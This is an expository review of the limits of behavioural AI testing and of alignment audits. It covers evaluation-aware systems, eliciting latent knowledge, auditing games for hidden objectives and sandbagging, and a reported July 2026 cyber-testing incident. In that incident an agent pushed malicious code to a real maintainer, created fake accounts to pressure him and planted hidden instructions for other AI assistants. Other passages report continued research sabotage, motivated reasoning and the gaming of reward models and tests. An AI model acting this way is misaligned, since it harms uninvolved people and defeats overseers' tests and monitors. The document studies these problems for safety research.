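In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car on data with hardly any snow, and the buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Let snow occur on a fraction ε of test drives and at least a fraction δ of real ones. Let L be the difference between the car's average loss in snow and its average loss otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester has to estimate the average loss in use, and the car may be either a safe one or an unsafe one that behaves identically except in snow. For at least one of these two cars, any method of estimation has an expected error of at least

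(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose it snows on 1 in 10,000 test drives and 9 in 10 real ones. Suppose also that the unsafe car has an average loss of 0.5 in snow and zero otherwise. The average loss in use is then 0.45 if the car is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.

| Test drives | Chance of meeting no snow | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.041 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.006 |

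If no test drive includes snow, the two cars produce identical records, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. The best compromise is 0.225, which is off by 0.225 for either car. With no tests at all, the formula understates this error by a factor of two.

Testers can solve this problem by driving the car in snow, because they can name the condition that matters. Srivastava proves that choosing each input based on earlier results gives testers no advantage if the affected inputs follow no pattern. But such inputs are, on average, no more common in use than in tests. The minimum error is then at most εL/4, or about 0.00001 for the car, so the danger is correspondingly small. Srivastava also proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that there are unsafe systems that no tester with black-box access and realistic computing power could distinguish from safe ones.

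These are results about the worst systems one could construct. As Srivastava acknowledges, they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

### Systems that respond to signs of testing

A car that fails in snow isn't responding to the test itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems that might be, and treats the question of what a passed test shows as a problem of identifiability. The main definitions are these:

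- A test regime E is a finite procedure that lets the tester observe the system after a limited set of histories.
- A hypothesis θ specifies how the system would behave after every history, tested or not. It gives a policy π(a | h, z), where z is any sign available to the system that correlates with being tested.
- A system is evaluation-aware if π depends on z.
- A hypothesis is verifiable under E if it is identifiable from the test results.

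A system could behave differently in tests because of a cue as slight as the formatting of a prompt, even if it has no concept of a test. It might rely on a feature that the tests happen to share, or it might use the cue to pursue different aims in different settings. Test results alone can't distinguish these two cases.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tester observes only finitely many histories, that policies can depend on z, and that two hypotheses agree on all the tested histories but differ on others. Given these assumptions, no test under E can tell the two hypotheses apart, because the probability of any test record depends on the tester's inputs, the signs present and the system's actions, which have the same probabilities under both hypotheses.

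The assumption that two such hypotheses exist already contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't require policies to depend on signs of testing, since the safe and unsafe cars would also satisfy the assumption if no test drive included snow. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Its practical use is to specify what a pass establishes, which is that the system belongs to the class of hypotheses that comply under E.

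Evaluation awareness also limits inference because it makes the tested inputs unrepresentative in exactly the respect that affects behaviour, so more tests of the same kind don't help. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. Guardrails are always visible in the tests but only half the time in use. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the first version failed in 0.009 per cent of test runs and the second in 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second in 48.4 per cent. A tester who thought of removing the guardrails would have found the difference almost at once.

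Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model whose behaviour depended on signs that it was being tested. He argues from this that ordinary training's preference for simple solutions doesn't rule out such systems. The example shows that developers can produce one deliberately, but it doesn't show how likely one is to arise unintentionally.

### Two reporters with the same answers

Sometimes more tests wouldn't help because nobody can tell whether the answers are right. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps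 showing a diamond. To predict the video correctly in these cases, the predictor has to take account of what really happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore assume that the information is inside the system, and ask how the owner could get it out.

The developers add a component called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. The direct translator states, in human terms, what the predictor's model implies. The human simulator states what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they reply as follows:

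| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief takes it after crudely covering the camera | no | no |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | no | yes |

Better training data can make more cases checkable. For example, someone who plans the tampering could label cases that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter could still get these right by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick that people know. If AI assistants taught people more about the vault, a reporter could simulate those better-informed people. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces them.

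Christiano and colleagues argue that training could produce the human simulator. They don't show that it would, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues give a formal version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's subjective model. A football referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes is honest but not truthful. If a system is capable enough and has enough information, the honest answer and the truthful answer are the same, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honest ones.

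However, honest behaviour in training may not carry over to other conditions. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will give the answers the evaluator believes. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may produce such a system. Their example is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the AI might have learned to predict the engineer's verdict, which would be wrong for code with a sufficiently subtle fault.

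Like Santos-Grueiro's theorem, the result for a perfect evaluator depends heavily on the assumption that the training method does not favour one system over another when both perform equally well in training. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, though nobody has shown that they favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. But a system's concepts may have no simple human counterparts, a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues stress.

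Inferring beliefs from the system's choices instead of its answers doesn't avoid the problem. The extraction procedures require a known goal, and Friedl and colleagues point out that a system may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training. A system whose goal is to keep the diamond safe and one whose goal is to make its owner believe the diamond is safe could have the same world model and still choose differently.

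### Claims about a stated distribution

A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by making a weaker claim, about only the system's average score. Suppose the tester draws inputs at random from the conditions of use and can score each output from 0 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, 738 samples are enough to estimate the average score to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, however irregular the system is and whatever it contains.

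In return, the tester has to assume that future use will resemble the samples and that the system treats test inputs as it would real ones. If the samples come from a substitute for real use, Srivastava shows that the estimate may be off by up to an additional τL, where τ is the total variation distance between the test and real-use input distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs). For the car, a distance of 0.1 could add an error of 0.05.

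Access to samples from real use matters more here than access to the system's internals. Srivastava shows that a white-box tester can avoid the black-box limits by using a probe to detect the affected inputs. With a probe that is right 95 per cent of the time, guaranteeing the precision just described requires about 49,000 samples from tests and as many from use. But a black-box tester with samples from use could reach the same precision by running the system on 738 of them.

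*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often new models will misbehave by running them on past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed. The main estimates cover only a filtered part of the traffic, which excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, among others.

Sampling cases, even from real use, doesn't distinguish the two reporters, because people can't score an answer about tampering they can't detect.

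### Tests that a system cannot recognise

Another reply is to make tests harder to recognise. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that current models can tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between signs of testing in the task and signs in the environment, such as a simulated user's replies. An odd task need not spoil a test if equally odd tasks are just as common in real use, because the system would then suspect a test in both settings. An unrealistic environment, however, occurs only in tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) makes the environment more realistic by running the tested model inside the real software it would use after release.

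Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on what such measures can achieve. Let Z be everything the system observes, and let R be the setting, which is a test half the time and real use the other half. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R, and is zero if it reveals nothing. If V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any set of actions, then

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)).

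Suppose the system's only clue to whether it is being tested is correct 55 per cent of the time. The mutual information is then about 0.005 (in natural units), so V is at most 0.1. Harmful behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of tests could therefore occur in up to 11 per cent of real cases. To guarantee a difference below 1 in 10,000, the mutual information would have to be below five billionths. Realistic tests thus protect much better against large differences in behaviour than against rare ones.

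*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) multiplies the limit by the greatest harm an action can do, which gives a limit on the difference in average harm between the two settings. This step requires an action to count as equally harmful in both. Santos-Grueiro says the result is not a safety guarantee, and the mutual information is generally too hard to compute for long interactions.

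If Z reveals almost nothing about R, the inputs must have nearly the same distribution in tests and in use, so this assumption amounts to representative sampling. A tester might instead assume that there are signs distinguishing tests from use but that this system can't detect them. Passing the tests doesn't support that claim about the system's internals, because a system that detected the signs could pass too.

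### Smoothness and simplicity

To draw conclusions about inputs unlike those tested, a tester has to assume something about the system, for example that small changes in input cause only small changes in output. If a car's stopping distance changes by at most 2 metres for each degree of temperature, tests at every fifth degree determine it to within 5 metres at the temperatures between. Testing this way becomes impractical when many conditions vary, since ten settings for each of 20 conditions make 10²⁰ combinations. The assumption is also doubtful for a language model, whose answer may depend on a single word.

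A tester could also assume a limited set of candidates. Suppose the system always gives the same output for the same input and is one of a million known designs, any two of which differ on at least 1 in 1,000 test inputs. After about 17,000 random tests, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that any wrong design still fits all the results. If only one design fits, the tester has identified the system's design and knows what it does on untested inputs too. But that knowledge of untested inputs depends on the system being on the list, which needs independent support.

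Preferring the simplest candidate is a weaker restriction, and Christiano and colleagues point out that it may not favour the direct translator. The direct translator only has to connect the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the human simulator has to model how people reason. But if the predictor's model is very large, connecting the concepts may be more complex than simulating a person. A preference for fast reporters has a similar weakness. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, but looking up the answer in a huge model may take longer than working out what a person would think.

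They also consider comparing answers across cases. If two cases are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, the reporter is probably a human simulator. A more elaborate bad reporter could avoid detection by keeping its answers consistent. They conclude that "leveraging information beyond the behavior seems necessary", and give the reporter's size and the calculations it performs as examples of such information.

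*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then having it answer as it would under an ideal evaluator. This assumes that the model will extrapolate correctly from the evaluators used in training to one that nobody can provide. But a human simulator could improve its answers at each training level by simulating better-informed people, and still fail to report tampering that none of those people could detect.

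## What alignment audits have been able to infer

An alignment audit checks whether an AI system has aims or habits its developers would not want. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to free up disk space and it deletes a customer database. The logs record what it did, but auditors may also want to establish whether it knew there was no backup, whether it believed the server was real or a practice copy, and what it was trying to achieve. They have to infer the answers, and each inference depends on the others. An agent that wants to protect the customers' data but thinks the server is a practice copy may delete the same files as an agent that knows the server is real and doesn't care.

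### Showing that information is present or absent

Behaviour can show that a system holds some information if the system couldn't do a task reliably without it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave replies that suited a female user, but denied knowing the user's sex when asked. Suppose an auditor receives 20 such models, each trained for a male or female user by coin toss, and correctly infers the sex from each model's replies. Guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so the models must hold the information. Their denials aren't evidence either way, because a model without the information would also deny having it.

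How strongly a result suggests that a system has some information depends on how much more likely the result is if the system has the information than if it doesn't. Reliable success can be millions of times more likely if it does. Failing or giving no answer may be equally likely either way, particularly if the system has learned to conceal what it knows. The same reasoning applies to searches for bad behaviour. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of the four models it tested, which is reassuring only to the extent that the tests would have revealed a tendency to sabotage.

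### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can measure how well audits work by training a fault into a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. They first trained it on invented documents about the graders' supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. After they trained it to exploit some of these biases, it also began to exploit others described only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

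Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tested the model's replies, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that each respond to few inputs. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

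This is weak evidence about the value of looking at internals, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. The data contained documents describing the graders' preferences, so an auditor could nearly reach the answer with a text search. Marks and colleagues also uncovered some of the preferences without examining the internals. They had the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training in concealment had little effect.

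*AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools more broadly, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An automated investigator did best with black-box tools, especially those in which another model wrote a wide variety of prompts. White-box tools sometimes helped, but tools that worked well on their own did not always improve the investigator's results. Cywiński and colleagues similarly found that one of the best ways to extract a secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model finish it.

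Black-box methods did worse in an auditing game that AISI used to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. The sandbagging models imitated weaker models well enough that the black-box methods failed to detect them. Probes were more promising but not reliable. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

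The difference probably lies in what the models were hiding. Flattery appears in a model's outputs once an auditor finds the right prompt. A successful sandbagger gives the same outputs on the test as a model that can't do the task, so studying those outputs more closely won't help. The organisers of all these experiments also knew the right answer. Auditors of an ordinary model have no known answer to check their conclusions against, and a fault that nobody planned may be harder to describe and to find.

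### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet and was running without the usual safeguards, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

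Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs across all the models tested.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI did not yet know in August how far the agent had believed that it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the incident:

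1. They took the record of the run just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and produced the kind of summary that agents on long tasks use when the full record no longer fits.
2. They removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.
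3. In some trials, the agent continued the task from the edited summary. A simulator without internet access invented the results of its commands, so nobody was at risk.
4. In others, they asked the agent directly about the maintainer and the likely harm.

When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 trials. If the trials were independent, this implies with 95 per cent confidence that it would do so at least 89 per cent of the time. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 trials.

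Other models continued from the same summary. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often attacked in circumstances where they said a real person would be harmed. This mismatch between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the investigators asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

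### Which beliefs fit the record

Several subjective models could have produced Mythos 5's behaviour in the replay:

| What the agent may have believed | Evidence from the replay |
|---|---|
| The maintainer is simulated, but only because nothing has suggested otherwise | Excluded, because 16 clarifications did not stop the attack |
| The maintainer is simulated, whatever the summary says | Possible, if the agent's view while working differs from its answers |
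| The maintainer is real, but completing the task matters more | Possible, and consistent with its early answers |
| Nothing in particular, because it continued its plan without considering who the maintainer was | Possible, since many attacks included no reasoning about harm |
| The whole replay is simulated, so nobody can be hurt | Possible, though its reasoning rarely raised the idea |

The replay also shows that at least one of three assumptions must be false, unless the agent saw through the replay and answered as if the story were true. The assumptions are that the agent had one stable belief about the maintainer, that it answered sincerely, and that it would always avoid harming real people.

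Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as the explanation, meaning that the agent's conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its answers contained more invalid arguments than any other model's, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of this, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, when the year was in fact 2026. Some arguments were circular, such as the claim that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise needed a way in.

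A strong expectation that everything in a hacking exercise is staged could explain why the errors all point the same way, but it doesn't so easily explain why Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The investigators saw this when they questioned it after every turn in trials with all 16 clarifications. Opus 5 reviewed what the agent had learned during those trials. In 18 of 25 cases it judged that this counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in only one that it counted in favour. Motivated reasoning would produce the drift in Mythos 5's answers, but the agent might also have read the record of its own attack and inferred that attacking must have been allowed.

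The agent may also have just been continuing its plan, since the edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, one of which was to submit code with a hidden payload. An explicit prohibition usually stopped the agent, so it was not ignoring the rest of the summary. It may have given much more weight to instructions than to facts that made the plan harmful.

Asking more questions of the same kind would not settle which explanation is right. Each question starts a new continuation in which the agent answers the investigators instead of attacking, so its answer may not reveal what it represented during the attack. Investigators could use a probe to look for that representation in the activations during the attack, and could intervene on it to test whether changing it stopped the attack.

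Anthropic's account is consistent with more than one explanation. In August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as two problems behind this and other incidents. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company's October assessment found severe overreach and dishonesty. The fake identities justify that description of the agent's conduct, but they don't show whether it thought it was deceiving a real person.

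### Different tests of the same models

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would attack someone outside the exercise. They read the models' written reasoning to find out why the models stopped when they did not go through with an attack:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
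|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their reasoning suggests that they would behave differently if an attack were easier. An auditor who recorded only completed attacks would have no reason to distinguish them.

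Results for one model also vary greatly between tests. Before release, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved roughly like Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 attempted delivery far less often in AISI's exercises. Part of that gap may exist only because Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of its own simulations of Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model. AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3 per cent. The two sets of simulations measured different things, so neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour.

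### Signs that models recognise a test

A model's suspicion that its surroundings are fake may bias results in the opposite direction from a suspicion that its alignment is being tested. A model that thinks its target is simulated may attack more readily than it would in real use, while one that thinks it is in an alignment test may behave better.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89 per cent of AISI's simulated exercises. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for each of the other models. Because GPT-6 Astra's figure was so high, Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replay. They still regard its attacks in the exercises as evidence of misalignment, because the targets were outside its assigned task.

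They also warn against taking such statements at face value. According to an addendum to GPT-6 Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Astra reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of OpenAI's internal traffic, where the work was real. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could do real damage, as the July incident showed.

In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. But when the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said in 45 per cent of its answers that it was an alignment test. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have been able to recognise the test without writing about it. Counting remarks in the reasoning therefore gives an uncertain estimate of awareness.

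Newer Claude models attacked less often and showed much more awareness of alignment testing. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains it. Models would behave well in recognisable tests under either explanation, so more of those tests would not resolve the disagreement.

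### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. This text is output, so it counts as behaviour even if users never see it. It also becomes input to the model's later steps and affects them. An auditor can test this influence by editing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes. But the auditor can't assume that the text is complete, because the model may also use information in its activations that it never writes down.

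A model's written reasoning can reveal behaviour, such as sabotage, that an auditor could miss if they saw only the finished work. In April 2026, AISI gave models partly completed tasks in which an agent had already begun to sabotage research, to see whether they would continue it. Among cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the earlier record included reasoning about it, its reasoning did not match the work it presented 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

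Mythos 5's reasoning was less helpful, because it often presented a harmful action as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its automatic monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the replay runs that continued the attack included any reasoning about harm. The absence of such reasoning doesn't show that a model was unaware of the harm, since Mythos 5 could describe the harm when asked.

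Auditors may also receive a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original text. In AISI's replays, between 15 and 45 per cent of the transcripts with summarised reasoning contained refusals to continue. The investigators think the refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries. If so, someone who relied on the summaries could have concluded that the agent had moral objections it never expressed.

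Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify the reasoning or the answers, since both come from the model under investigation. But they say they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning.

### How much access auditors need

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors should be able to inspect and modify a model. White-box access lets them calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, study the activations and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. They also called for information from outside the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results. To reduce the risk of theft, the developer could keep control of the weights while auditors worked through a remote interface or at a secure site.

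Later evidence supports part of this argument. In the sandbagging game, further training revealed abilities that prompting did not reliably bring out. White-box access can also help when a model suspects it is being tested. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic's researchers suppressed activations associated with the suspicion that a scenario was artificial, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. A black-box tester can make a scenario more realistic but can't suppress those activations.

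*AuditBench* found that its investigator did best with black-box tools, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better audit. White-box results also need interpretation, and a probe can be wrong. Many claims, such as estimates of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, don't require examining its internals.

AISI's investigation falls between the two kinds of access. The replay didn't require weights or activations, but it required the original transcripts, control over the agent's summary, unsummarised reasoning and models without their usual safeguards. Ordinary customers have few of these. The investigators say they lacked detailed information about training, which they would have needed to explain why the model behaved as it did. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for information from outside the model at least as strongly as their argument for access to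 its internals.

Developers still decide much of what auditors can see. eWeek reports that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. After an earlier set of incidents, however, Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents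 and no others of similar severity.
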